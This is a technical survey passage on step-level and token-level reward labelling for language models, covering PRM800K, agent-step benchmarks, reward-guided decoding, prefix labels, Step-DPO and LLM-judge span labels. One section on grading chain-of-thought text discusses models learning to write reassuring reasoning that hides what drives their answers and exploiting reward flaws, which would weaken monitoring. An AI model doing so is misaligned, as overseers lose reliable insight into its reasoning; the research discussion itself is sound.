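*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and about 48 times as many labelled solutions. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, with one step per line. The resulting set of labels, PRM800K, has 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. Without quality checks and steps that the labeller couldn't complete, it has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

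Labellers rated each step positive, neutral or negative. Lightman and colleagues define "neutral" slightly differently in their main text and their appendix. In the main text, neutral steps are ambiguous ones, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the appendix, a step that is correct, reasonable and easy to verify is positive if it makes progress and neutral if it doesn't, and all other steps are negative. A subtly misleading step is therefore neutral under the first definition and probably negative under the second. This hardly affected their own results, since counting neutral steps as positive rather than negative changed the share of problems solved by less than one percentage point. It matters more to anyone using the neutral labels to study steps that make no progress.

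In phase 1 of PRM800K, which produced about 40,000 labels, labellers saw several candidate next steps for the same partial solution and rated each one. If all were bad, they could write their own. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step. Phase 1 is the closest PRM800K comes to collecting preferences, although its labels don't rank one positive candidate above another. Labelling was slow because many candidates were nearly identical and some solutions contained long stretches of reasonable steps that made little progress.

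In phase 2, labellers read a complete solution from the top and stopped at the first negative step. Later steps have no label, whereas Uesato and colleagues counted them as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule partly to keep the comparison with answer checking simple. With either method, a correct solution counts as right throughout, and the step labels add only the location of the first mistake in an incorrect one.

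The researchers also chose which solutions labellers would see. In each of ten rounds, they sampled many solutions per problem, ranked them with their current process reward model, and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones with a wrong final answer, which they call "convincing wrong-answer solutions". The wrong answer shows that at least one step is bad, and the high score shows that the reward model failed to detect it. Labelling such a solution therefore corrects a known error in the model and improves it much more than labelling an obvious mistake would. The researchers retrained the reward model after each round. In a simulation, labels on solutions selected this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly sampled ones.

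Selection reduced the share of solutions that end in the right answer from 85.1% in phase 1 to 13.2% in phase 2. But 74.1% of the labelled steps in phase 2 are correct, because a convincing wrong solution usually starts with correct steps.

Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to steer them towards one approach. Before phase 2, each labeller rated 30 test problems and had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers mixed more test problems into the later work and removed labellers whose quality dropped. Labellers could still qualify while disagreeing with the researchers on up to a quarter of the test, so the dataset presumably contains a fair amount of noise.

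### Steps against final answers

Lightman and colleagues' reward model scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct, which slightly favours short solutions. A solution with five steps at 0.95 each scores 0.77, while one with twenty steps at 0.98 each scores 0.67, although each of its steps is more likely to be correct.

For 500 MATH problems that they had kept out of training, they sampled 1,860 solutions each and took the one with the highest score. It had the right answer for 78.2% of problems. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, which picks the most common answer, and the process model's lead grew as the number of solutions to choose from increased. The researchers also tried recent exam questions that the models couldn't have seen before, with 100 solutions per question:

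| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The process model did best on every exam, but these results don't isolate the value of step labels. The outcome model trained on a different, much larger set of solutions, chosen at random. Its labels also came from an automatic check that accepts a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, as in the mug problem.

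To remove both differences, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller models on identical solutions. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large process reward model to label solutions instead. They trained one set of models on its labels for steps up to the first mistake, another on its labels for whether the whole solution was free of mistakes, and a third on the automatic answer check. Step labels worked best at every amount of data, and the large model's labels for whole solutions worked better than the answer check.

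The comparison between step labels and whole-solution verdicts is the cleanest evidence that locating errors helps, because both kinds of label came from the same judge and covered the same solutions. However, the judge was a model, which labels more consistently than a crowd of people, so the benefit of human step labels could be smaller. Lightman and colleagues also used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

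"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes the weaker result of Uesato and colleagues to scale. In its small-model experiments, a small amount of step labelling worked about as well as a large amount of answer checking, and step labels did better only as their number grew. This explanation fits both sets of results, though the two studies also differ in problem difficulty and model strength.

### Reasoning that corrects itself or makes no progress

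Newer reasoning models often start again after a mistake. If the mug solution had continued after step 3 with "Wait, 72 − 5 is 67, so sales are $335", labellers following the rule of Uesato and colleagues would mark that line incorrect because it follows a mistake. A reward model trained on many such labels would learn to penalise corrections. The labellers in phase 2 of PRM800K would never have reached the line. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes labelling a step incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake, and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach.

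*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected human labels on 1,236 solutions in maths, programming, science and general reasoning. The solutions averaged 4,418 tokens, too long to label line by line, and many steps were too trivial to judge. GPT-4 therefore first grouped the steps into about 16 sections per solution, each covering one subtask. Annotators with postgraduate degrees recorded whether each section was useful, whether it contained an error, whether it tried a new strategy, and whether it reflected correctly on earlier work. For each error, they also marked the first wrong step and wrote an explanation and a correction.

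Annotators judged 27% of the sections redundant and about two-thirds of the reflections useless. Both figures probably overstate the waste in typical reasoning, because He and colleagues used automatic checks to select solutions that were likely to be wrong.

Separate labels for usefulness and correctness let a trainer avoid rewarding true but empty lines such as "Now I need to find the profit". *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of logic puzzles, describes a finer scheme in which annotators split each step into a premise and a conclusion. Restatements get their own category. In the mug solution, step 2 would be a "deductive failure", since a correct premise leads to a wrong conclusion. Step 3 would be a "compounded failure", and step 5 would be "fortuitous correctness", where a flawed premise leads to the right conclusion. These categories keep most of the information that the first-error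 convention discards, but they require several judgements per step.

Labels beyond the first mistake also make new tests possible. For *MagiC* (2025), annotators marked the wrong steps in reasoning about images and wrote corrections. The researchers then inserted a run of wrong steps into a model's answer, let the model continue, and counted how often it reached the human correction. A first-error label isn't enough for this test because it doesn't show where the run ends.

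A more basic problem is that the format relies on known answers, and some fields have no agreed answers. Uesato and colleagues' definition of a major mistake refers to a correct solution, and Lightman and colleagues needed known answers to choose what to label. Two competent lawyers might disagree about whether the second paragraph of an argument is a mistake or a matter of judgement, and they would then give opposite labels to everything after it. Asking annotators which of two next paragraphs is better would require less agreement about what counts as an error, but they would have to read several alternatives at each point, which made phase 1 of PRM800K slow.

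### Actions as steps

When a model works as an agent, a step is an action such as a search, a click or an email. Some actions can't be undone, and others are sensible but lead nowhere. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,509 human labels on 1,000 runs, from five models attempting 200 tasks each. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, such as opening a valid link that returns an error. It gets −1 if it is wrong or harmful, such as inventing evidence or repeating a failed action unchanged. After a mistake, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated subtask. By this rule, step 4 of the mug solution could count as correct.

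Two experts labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. The rule about dependent steps probably raises this figure, because experts who agree on a mistake will usually agree on the steps that follow from it. Both experts could also see labels suggested by three language models. Fan and colleagues report that the final labels matched each model's suggestions only 67–72% of the time, and infer that the suggestions did not fundamentally bias the experts. The experts clearly weren't copying, but the suggestions could still have pushed both towards the same label on hard steps. Having people label some runs without suggestions would test this.

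The rule also makes the labels harder to interpret, since one uncorrected mistake at step 3 of an eight-step run can cause six steps to be labeled incorrect. In one group of web research tasks, 62.6% of the steps in failed runs were incorrect, compared with 12.4% in successful runs. These figures don't establish Fan and colleagues' conclusion that runs fail through an accumulation of mistakes rather than a single one. A high share of correct steps also doesn't mean that an agent is good. The weakest of the five models had a relatively high share because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks.

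A run's success or failure does not determine whether each step in it was good. *CUARewardBench* (2025), which covers agents that operate a computer, deliberately includes good actions from failed runs and bad actions from successful ones. It contains 182 good and 164 bad actions, and does not label every action in a run. The paper reports that redundant actions were much harder to identify reliably than incorrect ones, and less harmful.

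For *SeekJudge* (2026), people labelled each step of computer tasks in 177 applications, and about 500 of the roughly 5,000 steps were errors. A judge that never reported an error would therefore be right about 90% of the time. For this reason, *SeekJudge* reports F1, a score that is high only if a judge finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms.

For long searches, labelling every step may not be worthwhile. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), annotators mark only the earliest decision that made a run fail, and a tolerance range of nearby steps. When a search tool returns bad evidence, they mark the step that requested it if the request was wrong, and otherwise the step that misused the result. A language model first proposes likely error regions, and then one annotator checks each case. The proposals reduce how much annotators have to read, but annotators may overlook errors outside those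 regions. With only one annotator per case, these labels can't be used to calculate agreement between annotators.

Judging how an agent worked seems harder than judging whether it succeeded. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an automatic verifier agreed with human labels less often about the process than about the outcome in all three test settings. The researchers attribute this to process judgements being more subjective. The verifier might also be worse at them, and comparing human annotators with each other would help separate the two explanations.

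### The objection to rewarding reasoning text

Developers can also use step labels to reward the reasoning a model writes before its answer, known as its chain of thought. Researchers read this text for signs of cheating or confusion, and some worry that rewarding it would teach models to write reassuring steps without changing what drives their answers. Lightman and colleagues argue that step rewards make reasoning easier to interpret and encourage methods people endorse, whereas rewards for answers alone may lead a model to exploit flaws in the reward. But as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, written steps don't necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning, so a reward for good steps could improve the text without improving the reasoning behind it. OpenAI reported in 2026 that automated graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought in some training runs. It found no clear sign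 that the text had become less useful for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed with that analysis. OpenAI still expects that enough training pressure on the text would make it less informative, and aims not to grade it during reinforcement learning. This concern is weaker when developers use step labels only to choose among finished solutions, because that doesn't change the model that wrote them.

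## Preferences between unfinished responses

A reward model can also steer a language model while it writes, which again leaves the language model itself unchanged. The name for this is reward-guided text generation, and it works one token at a time. In the procedure that Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) analyse in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, the language model proposes its most likely next tokens (ten in their experiments). A program adds each candidate to the text so far, has the reward model score the resulting prefix, and computes

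score(token) = log p(token) + β × r(prefix ending in that token)

where p is the language model's own probability for the token, r is the reward, and β here sets the strength of the steering. The program then takes the token with the highest score, or samples in proportion to e^score.

Suppose the Moon answer has reached "It is". The language model gives a probability of 0.6 to "the" (as in "the only moon") and 0.3 to "one" (as in "one of many"). The reward model scores the prefix ending in "the" as 0 and the prefix ending in "one" as 1. With β at 1.5, the program picks "one" over "the" 69% of the time, compared with 33% without steering.

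Using a reward model to guide generation appeals to people who can't afford to fine-tune a large model, since the reward model can be much smaller and can guide several language models. But this method needs scores for unfinished text, and most preference datasets only compare finished responses.

### Scoring prefixes with an ordinary reward model

The simplest option is to feed the unfinished text to an ordinary reward model, as an earlier method called ARGS did. Rashid and colleagues prove that this has no guarantee of working. A reward model that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses may give prefixes any scores at all. The proof treats the reward of a response as the sum of the rewards of its tokens, and the score of a prefix as the sum up to that point. Training on complete responses fixes only the final sum. Suppose a three-token response should score 2:

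| Token rewards | Score after one token | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5, −4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Both rows fit the same comparisons of complete responses. If every response followed the pattern 0, 0, 2, steering would change nothing before the last token. With 5, −4, 1, it would push hard towards the first token and then away from the second.

The theorem describes the worst case. An actual reward model uses the same network to score prefixes and complete responses, and a prefix often resembles a short response, so its scores for prefixes may still be reasonable. The results suggest that they partly are. When GPT-2-large summarised Reddit posts, the average reward of its summaries was −0.11 without steering and 1.57 with ARGS. Some of that gain may come from ARGS always taking the top-scoring token, whereas the unsteered model sampled at random, but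 such a large gain would be surprising if the prefix scores were arbitrary.

### Inherited labels

Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model on prefixes too, with labels that need no further annotation. If one response beat another, the first i tokens of the winner count as better than the first i tokens of the loser. For prefixes of length i, the loss is

L_i = −log σ( r(first i tokens of the winner) − r(first i tokens of the loser) )

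averaged over the comparisons, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the function in the Bradley-Terry formula. They pad the shorter response when the lengths differ, so some late comparisons set a complete short response against an unfinished long one.

An inherited label can easily be wrong about a particular prefix, as with the sound opening of answer A about the Moon. Rashid and colleagues give a statistical justification for using such labels. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, σ of the gap between two prefixes' scores equals the probability that a response starting with one beats a response starting with the other. If responses that start with one prefix beat those that start with another 7 times in 10, the learned gap is log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. So if most answers that open like A won, A's opening would still get a high score.

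The condition of unlimited data is hard to meet because a prefix of more than a few words may occur only once in a dataset. In practice the reward model has to generalise from similar openings. A single score per prefix also can't reproduce every set of win rates. If opening X beats Y 70% of the time and Y beats Z 70% of the time, the two score gaps add up to 1.69, which implies that X beats Z 84% of the time. Real win rates may not fit this pattern, in which case the scores can only approximate them.

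The labels are also more useful at some points in a response than at others. While the two responses share the same words, their prefixes are identical, so the gap between their scores is always 0 and the label gives no signal. The first token where they differ provides the kind of comparison that steering requires, because steering chooses among candidate tokens that all follow the same text. After that token, the text before the compared tokens differs too. Each pair of responses therefore supplies at most one comparison that matches how the program will use the scores.

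In the main experiment, a separate reward model, trained on complete responses, scored 100 Reddit summaries from each method:

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| No steering | −0.11 |
| Steering with an ordinary reward model (ARGS) | 1.57 |
| Steering with inherited labels, always taking the top token | 2.06 |
| Steering with inherited labels, sampling | 2.36 |
| Best of ten unsteered summaries | 2.20 |
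| Fine-tuning with DPO | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuning with PPO | 2.41 |

The advantage of 2.36 over 1.57 overstates the value of the labels, because ARGS scored 1.57 while always taking the top token. Under the same decoding rule, the labels gave 2.06, and that gain of 0.49 is less than two standard errors. A comparison summary by summary might be more decisive. The amount of prefix data also mattered. The reward was 1.64 with as many prefix pairs as original comparisons, 2.36 with twice as many, and 2.23 with three times as many.

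Results on other tasks were mixed. For dialogue with Llama-2-7B, inherited labels scored −0.88 and ARGS −0.97, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.46). On UltraFeedback prompts, the scores were 0.21 for inherited labels and 0.01 for ARGS (p = 0.04), and in 20 human evaluations inherited labels won 9, tied 10 and lost 1. Rashid and colleagues also tested the corrected translations that Kreutzer and colleagues had collected, treating the corrected version as the winner. Edited pairs suit inherited labels well because the labels only start to count at the first correction. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 31.7 without steering to 33.2, but each figure has an uncertainty of about 3.5. These results are dated. GPT-2-large was already five years old in 2024, and current models are unlikely to give the same numbers.

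### Four meanings of a better prefix

Inherited labels answer one question about a prefix, and a trainer may want the answer to another. "This prefix is better" can have at least four meanings:

| Meaning | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|
| The text so far is better | A judgement of the fragment as it stands |
| Its response won | The result of a whole-response comparison |
| Its average continuation is better | The mean score of many completions, as in rollout labelling |
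| Its best continuation is better | The score of the best possible completion |

These meanings can conflict. Suppose prefix P leads to a response worth 0.9 in 10% of cases and 0.2 otherwise, while prefix Q always leads to one worth 0.5. P has the better best case but a lower average, 0.27. Inherited labels would also favour Q, because responses from P would win only 10% of the comparisons. A third prefix, R, leads to a response worth 0.6 in 70% of cases and 0 otherwise. Its average is only 0.42, but inherited labels would favour it over Q because its responses would win 70% of the comparisons. None of these numbers measures the quality of the text written so far.

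The average score also depends on which model completes the response. If a stronger model could turn P into a response that scores 0.9 half the time, P would average 0.55 and overtake Q, even though P's text had not changed.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, argue for scoring an opening by the best response it can lead to, partly against their own earlier method. In their counterexample to inherited labels, an excellent response beats a mediocre one, which beats two poor ones. The excellent response shares its opening with the two poor ones, so that opening has one win and two losses against the mediocre response's opening. It therefore gets the lower score, and steering leads away from the best response available. Averaging can also miss the best response. An opening that leads to rewards of 6 and −6 equally often averages 0, so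 it scores below one that always leads to 4. They add that an average depends on the language model that writes the continuations, which is the model that steering should improve.

Checking every possible completion of a prefix is impossible, so they train the reward model to satisfy a local rule:

V(prefix) = the highest V(prefix + one more token), over all possible next tokens

Applying the rule repeatedly carries the score of the best complete response back to its first token. Training alternates between the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses and a loss equal to half the squared difference between the two sides of the rule. The second loss requires no labels. The reward model scores every token in the vocabulary at once, so finding the maximum takes a single pass. This also makes steering faster. Generating 100 summaries took 5 minutes, compared with 31 minutes for the method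 with inherited labels.

Steering a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by best continuations gave its Reddit summaries an average reward of 2.05, compared with 1.56 for inherited labels, 1.46 for ARGS, 1.15 for average continuations and 0.98 without steering. The standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.19, so the advantage of best continuations is probably real. The order was the same on dialogue, but with 50 samples, the gap between best continuations (1.80) and inherited labels (1.63) is only weak evidence of a difference. Neither experiment isolates the effect of what the label means, because the new reward model also had a different architecture and loss.

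The best case has a serious weakness as a measure of text, because almost any opening has some excellent completion. After the false third sentence about the Moon, the model could write "In fact, that is wrong: most large moons do this" and finish well, so a prefix with the error might score nearly as high as one without it. That is reasonable if the program can reliably find the good completion. But the steering formula also includes the language model's own probabilities, which may make that completion very unlikely, and taking the maximum over tens of thousands of tokens will tend to select one that the reward model has overrated. The average therefore seems safer for a model that writes poorly.

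### How people judge fragments

None of these prefix labels came from a person who compared two prefixes. Rashid and colleagues (2024) describe partial text as hard for human annotators to compare, which is plausible, but they give no direct evidence for it. For another purpose, they ran a small test with 40 pairs of human-written summaries. They cut ten pairs at 25% of their length, ten at 50% and ten at 75%, and left ten complete. Two people chose the summary in each pair that looked more promising to complete, or called the pair a tie. With ties removed, an ordinary reward model agreed with them on 50%, 43% and 50% of the truncated pairs, and on 80% of the complete ones.

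One would expect this pattern from the theorem about arbitrary scores, but with at most ten pairs at each length, the difference could easily be chance. Even if it is real, either the model's scores for fragments or the people's choices could be unreliable. Rashid and colleagues don't report the share of ties or the agreement between the two people, which would help separate these explanations. "More promising to complete" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the fragment's likely completion or its best possible one.

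Studies in which people compared unfinished behaviour provide better evidence. Christiano and colleagues (2017) used people's choices between short clips of Atari play, and assumed in their training formula that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, think people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They give the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, yet most people would presumably prefer its driving.

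To measure decision quality they use regret, which for a task without randomness is

regret = V(start) − ( reward during the clip + V(end) )

where V is the reward that perfect play would collect from that position onwards. Take a game that costs 1 point per move until the player reaches a goal, and two clips that begin five moves away. In one, the player makes two moves towards the goal, so regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the other, the player makes two moves away from it, so regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips cost 2 points, so the usual formula predicts an even split. When regret replaces reward in the formula, the prediction is that 98% of people prefer the player who approaches the goal.

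Knox and colleagues tested the reward and regret formulas on a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid to make a delivery. The van earns $50 for arriving, loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and loses small amounts along the way. Workers learned the rules by playing, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Predicting 50% for every choice would have given a loss of 0.69. The reward formula had a loss of 0.62 and the regret formula 0.57, so they typically gave people's actual choices probabilities of about 54% and 57%. The regret formula predicted people's choices better but still left most of the variation unexplained. With the full dataset, both formulas led to near-optimal driving. With small training sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret formula led to near-optimal driving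 more often than the reward formula.

For text, two prefixes that answer the same prompt have the same V(start). If reward arrives only at the end of a response, neither prefix has any yet, so the comparison depends only on V(end), the reward of the best possible completion. A person who judges openings by the quality of the writer's decisions is therefore giving best-continuation labels, in the sense of the 2025 paper by Rashid and colleagues. It is unclear whether people can do this for text. The workers in the van experiment could see the whole map and knew what everything cost, whereas an annotator knows far less about half an essay.

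Trainers who assume the wrong reading can misinterpret what the model has learned. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 follow-up, examines this problem. If people judge decisions while the trainer's formula assumes they add up reward, the trained model estimates how good each action was compared with the best one available, and the trainer mistakes this estimate for reward. One response is to change how people choose. Knox and colleagues suspected that training or interface design could do this, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes up the idea. It also adds a third reading, in which people prefer the clip that most improves the expected outcome.

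The two formulas agree for complete responses to the same prompt, because nothing remains to be written and V(end) is 0. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for text. The method is called "token-level" because it measures the model's drift from the reference model at every token, but it trains on ordinary whole-response comparisons.

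### Two next steps after the same prefix

Much of the ambiguity disappears when two candidates follow the same text and differ only in the next step. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, built a training method on such pairs for maths problems. Its loss is the DPO loss with steps in place of responses:

L = −log σ( β log [π(s_win | c) / π_ref(s_win | c)] − β log [π(s_lose | c) / π_ref(s_lose | c)] )

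Here c is the problem plus the correct steps so far, s_win and s_lose are the two candidate next steps, π is the model in training, and π_ref is the reference model. Ordinary DPO also ignores a shared opening, but it trains the model against everything in the losing response after that opening, whereas Step-DPO trains it against only s_lose.

Lai and colleagues made about 10,000 pairs in three stages. They first had the model solve problems with known answers and kept the solutions with wrong final answers. A person or GPT-4 then checked each solution step by step until the first error, which became the losing step. Finally, the model continued several times from the last correct step, and the researchers took the winning step from a continuation that reached the right answer. Because a right answer can follow from a wrong step, a person or GPT-4 could also filter out winning steps that were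 wrong.

One of their problems is to find the least positive integer x such that x + 4609 leaves the same remainder as 2104 on division by 12. The model correctly reduces this to finding a positive equivalent of −2505. The losing step adds 12 × 210 and gets 30 instead of 15. The winning step divides −2505 by 12, gets a remainder of −9, and adds 12 to reach the correct answer of 3.

Nobody has to compare the two steps directly. The losing step is chosen because it was judged wrong, and the winning step because one continuation succeeded and perhaps because it was also judged right. The result has the form of a preference label, but like the verdicts behind it, it can't rank two correct steps or two wrong ones. Annotators only need to find errors, not correct them. Lai and colleagues advise against using corrections by people or GPT-4 as winners, because the model would have been very unlikely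 to write such text itself and they found its own steps more effective for training.

Step-DPO raised accuracy on the 5,000 test problems of MATH by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points for models with 7 billion parameters. The largest gain was 3.0 points, for a model with 72 billion parameters that rose from 61.7% to 64.7%. The publicly released chat version of that model started at 69.4% and gained only 1.4 points. Gains on the easier GSM8K ranged from zero to 1.6 points. Lai and colleagues report that ordinary DPO brings only marginal improvements on such problems, which they attribute to its penalising correct early steps along with the error.

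When two steps share a prefix, the "better" one can be the one that is more correct or the one that is more likely to succeed. A correct step might begin a long calculation that the model usually gets wrong, while a step with a small slip might lead to an approach on which the model usually notices and recovers. Searching for the first error favors the correct step, while sampling many continuations favors the one with the slip. Tree-search methods generally take the second approach, trying several next steps at each point and estimating how well each one tends to turn out. MCTS-DPO, described in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), forms pairs from steps with high and low estimates, which are based on the model's evaluation of its own work.

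*GPO* (2025) gives a theorem for such pairs when the reference model writes both next steps after a shared prefix and the step with the higher advantage wins. A step's advantage, A, is how much it raises the expected final reward above the average for that point. Under these conditions, the policy that minimises the per-step DPO loss also maximises the log-probability of the reference model's steps, with each step weighted by e^(A/β). At β = 0.5, a step with an advantage of 0.3 gets a weight of about 1.8, and one with an advantage of −0.3 gets about 0.55. The label therefore depends on the average final reward after each step when the reference model writes the rest of the response.

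Labels can mean different things even when methods share a name. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses Step-DPO as a baseline, but there a process reward model labels the steps, based on at least eight sampled completions per step. Lai and colleagues' losing steps are mistakes that a checker found, whereas a losing step in this baseline is one from which the model tended not to reach the right answer.

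Training only at the first error has drawn criticism too. *CPL* (2024) accepts that it may give more accurate preferences but objects that it explores too few lines of reasoning. Its own method accounts for the gap between the two steps' advantages. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) objects that Step-DPO ignores every step except the first error and depends on people or GPT-4 to find the errors. It uses a process reward model to weight all the steps in a solution. Step-Controlled DPO, as *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it, avoids the search for errors by generating flawed continuations from a step chosen in advance. That makes the location of the error certain and the labels cheap, but the model learns from manufactured mistakes, which may differ from the ones it makes unprompted.

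## Labels written by LLM judges

Lai and colleagues let GPT-4 replace a person in checking solutions step by step. Other researchers have language models write all of their fine-grained labels, which is usually cheaper than hiring people and can continue during training. The judge model receives the prompt, the response and some instructions, and writes text that a program must convert into a number for each token or step. The judge may be wrong about the response, or the program may attach a correct judgement to the wrong words.

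### Critics that mark spans

Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, paired the model in training with a second model, the critic, that marks spans in each output. The critic's prompt defines the task, lists the annotation steps, gives a few worked examples (usually three) and ends with the text to label. In an experiment on sentiment, the critic copied out the shortest phrases that carried positive or negative feeling, or answered that there were none. Each token in a positive span earned +1, each token in a negative span −1, and every other token 0. The full reward for a token is

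r_t = α₁ × r_ex + α₂ × r_in

where r_in is the critic's label and r_ex is the ordinary reward for the whole text, which is 0 until the last token. The sentiment experiment used weights of 1 and 0.2.

One example in the critic's prompt is "I didn't enjoy the book because the story was quite boring", with "didn't enjoy" and "quite boring" as the negative spans. If each word is a token, the four marked words add 4 × −0.2 = −0.8 to the total reward. A critic that marked all eleven words would add −2.2. The instruction to mark the shortest phrase therefore affects both the size and the location of the penalty.

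When GPT-3.5 acted as the critic in training GPT-2-large, 59% of continuations of negative openings were positive, compared with 43% for ordinary PPO. The highest toxicity among several samples averaged 0.050, compared with 0.081 for Wu and colleagues, who scored each sentence with a classifier. The method also worked when the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 criticised its own text. The share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts was 3.7%, down from 12.5% with ordinary PPO.

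These gains could come from GPT-3.5 adding a second judgment of whether a text is toxic, rather than from its locating the faults. Training on the critic's labels alone beat training on the classifier's score alone. To isolate the value of the labels, Cao and colleagues gave the same rewards to random tokens at the same average rate, and the advantage disappeared. They attribute the advantage to the critic's accuracy in locating toxic tokens. But their control, like the random marks in the translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues, also discards the information about which texts were toxic. Shuffling the critic's marks within each text would have kept that information and tested location by itself.

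A critic can't locate the parts of a text that earn reward unless it can recognise what the reward measures. When summaries were rewarded for word overlap with a human-written summary that the critic couldn't see, the critic's labels didn't significantly improve the overlap. The labels did raise the average score from 3.25 to 3.88 when the reward came from a model trained on human comparisons.

For summaries, the prompt also gives the critic the overall score and an instruction to mark fewer spans when that score is high. This keeps the two rewards consistent, but a wrong overall score can also produce wrong marks, because a critic given a low score for a good summary has instructions to find faults in it.

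### From a quotation to token labels

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, have GPT-4o write a critique before it lists any spans. A prompt in their style for the Moon answer might read:

> Here is a question, "Why do people on Earth always see the same side of the Moon?", and an answer [the four sentences of answer A]. Work out which of the answer's claims are accurate. Then write a one-paragraph critique. Finally, list up to two phrases that most improve the answer and up to two that most harm it. Copy each phrase exactly, and list only phrases that the critique supports. Use JSON.

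A good judge could produce this output:

```
{
  "critique": "The account of the Moon's spin is accurate, but most
     large moons keep one face towards their planet.",
  "good_spans": ["The Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's early, faster spin"],
  "poor_spans": ["the only moon in the solar system"]
}
```

The program searches the answer for the poor span and finds it at characters 108 to 140. It then looks up which tokens cover those characters. Working with characters is necessary because GPT-4o and the model in training divide text into tokens differently, so a token number from one would point to the wrong place in the other. If each word is one token, the third sentence receives these labels:

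| Tokens | Label |
|---|---|
| It, is | 0 |
| the, only, moon, in, the, solar, system | −1 |
| that, does, this, the full stop | 0 |

The tokens in the good span in sentence 4 get +1. Sentences 1 and 2 are true but get 0, because the prompt asks only for the most important phrases. As with human marks, a missing mark doesn't indicate a judgment about the text's quality.

If the judge had written "the only moon in our solar system", the search would have found no match and the label would have been lost. Wang and colleagues report that between 0.9% and 2.5% of GPT-4o's spans had no exact match, and they removed these. That rate is low, but the check catches only misquotations, and a judge can accurately quote the wrong phrase. A short quotation can also match in several places, as "Moon" does in sentences 1 and 4. Asking for the sentence number along with the phrase would show which one the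 judge meant. The program gives a token 0 if it is only partly inside a span.

Omissions are harder to handle. In one example, the critique complains that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection, but the spans marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", neither of which is that fault. These labels are valid under the prompt's definition, in which a phrase is poor if something more important could replace it. Training then makes these phrases less likely in the hope that the missing point will replace them, but the labels don't identify that point.

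The critique seems to matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of model on spans that GPT-4o had listed without reasoning or explaining first:

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Spans alone | Critique, then spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-L, overlap with a reference) | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Code (average share of problems solved) | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| Open questions (AlpacaEval win rate) | 32.4% | 28.6% | 34.7% |

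On code and open questions, span labels without a critique gave worse results than a single reward for the whole response. Fine-grained labels can therefore do more harm than good when they are made carelessly.

Labelling more text didn't help either. A version that labelled about 70% of the tokens in each summary, many of them function words, scored 0.196, about the same as the model before any reinforcement learning. The version that labelled a few selected spans covered about 30% of the tokens. Labelling all tokens in a span equally also worked better than giving extra weight to nouns and verbs (0.237) or to the earliest tokens (0.253).

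The judge doesn't need to quote the response if a program splits it into segments first. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) splits responses at sentence-ending punctuation. GPT-4o then scores every sentence from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, with a separate prompt for each quality so that one score doesn't influence another. This prevents misquotation, but a crude splitter can still break "27.3 days" into two sentences. Some of the qualities also suit whole responses better. In the paper's illustration, sentences with full marks for correctness get 1 or 2 for completeness, as expected, since a single sentence can't cover the whole question.

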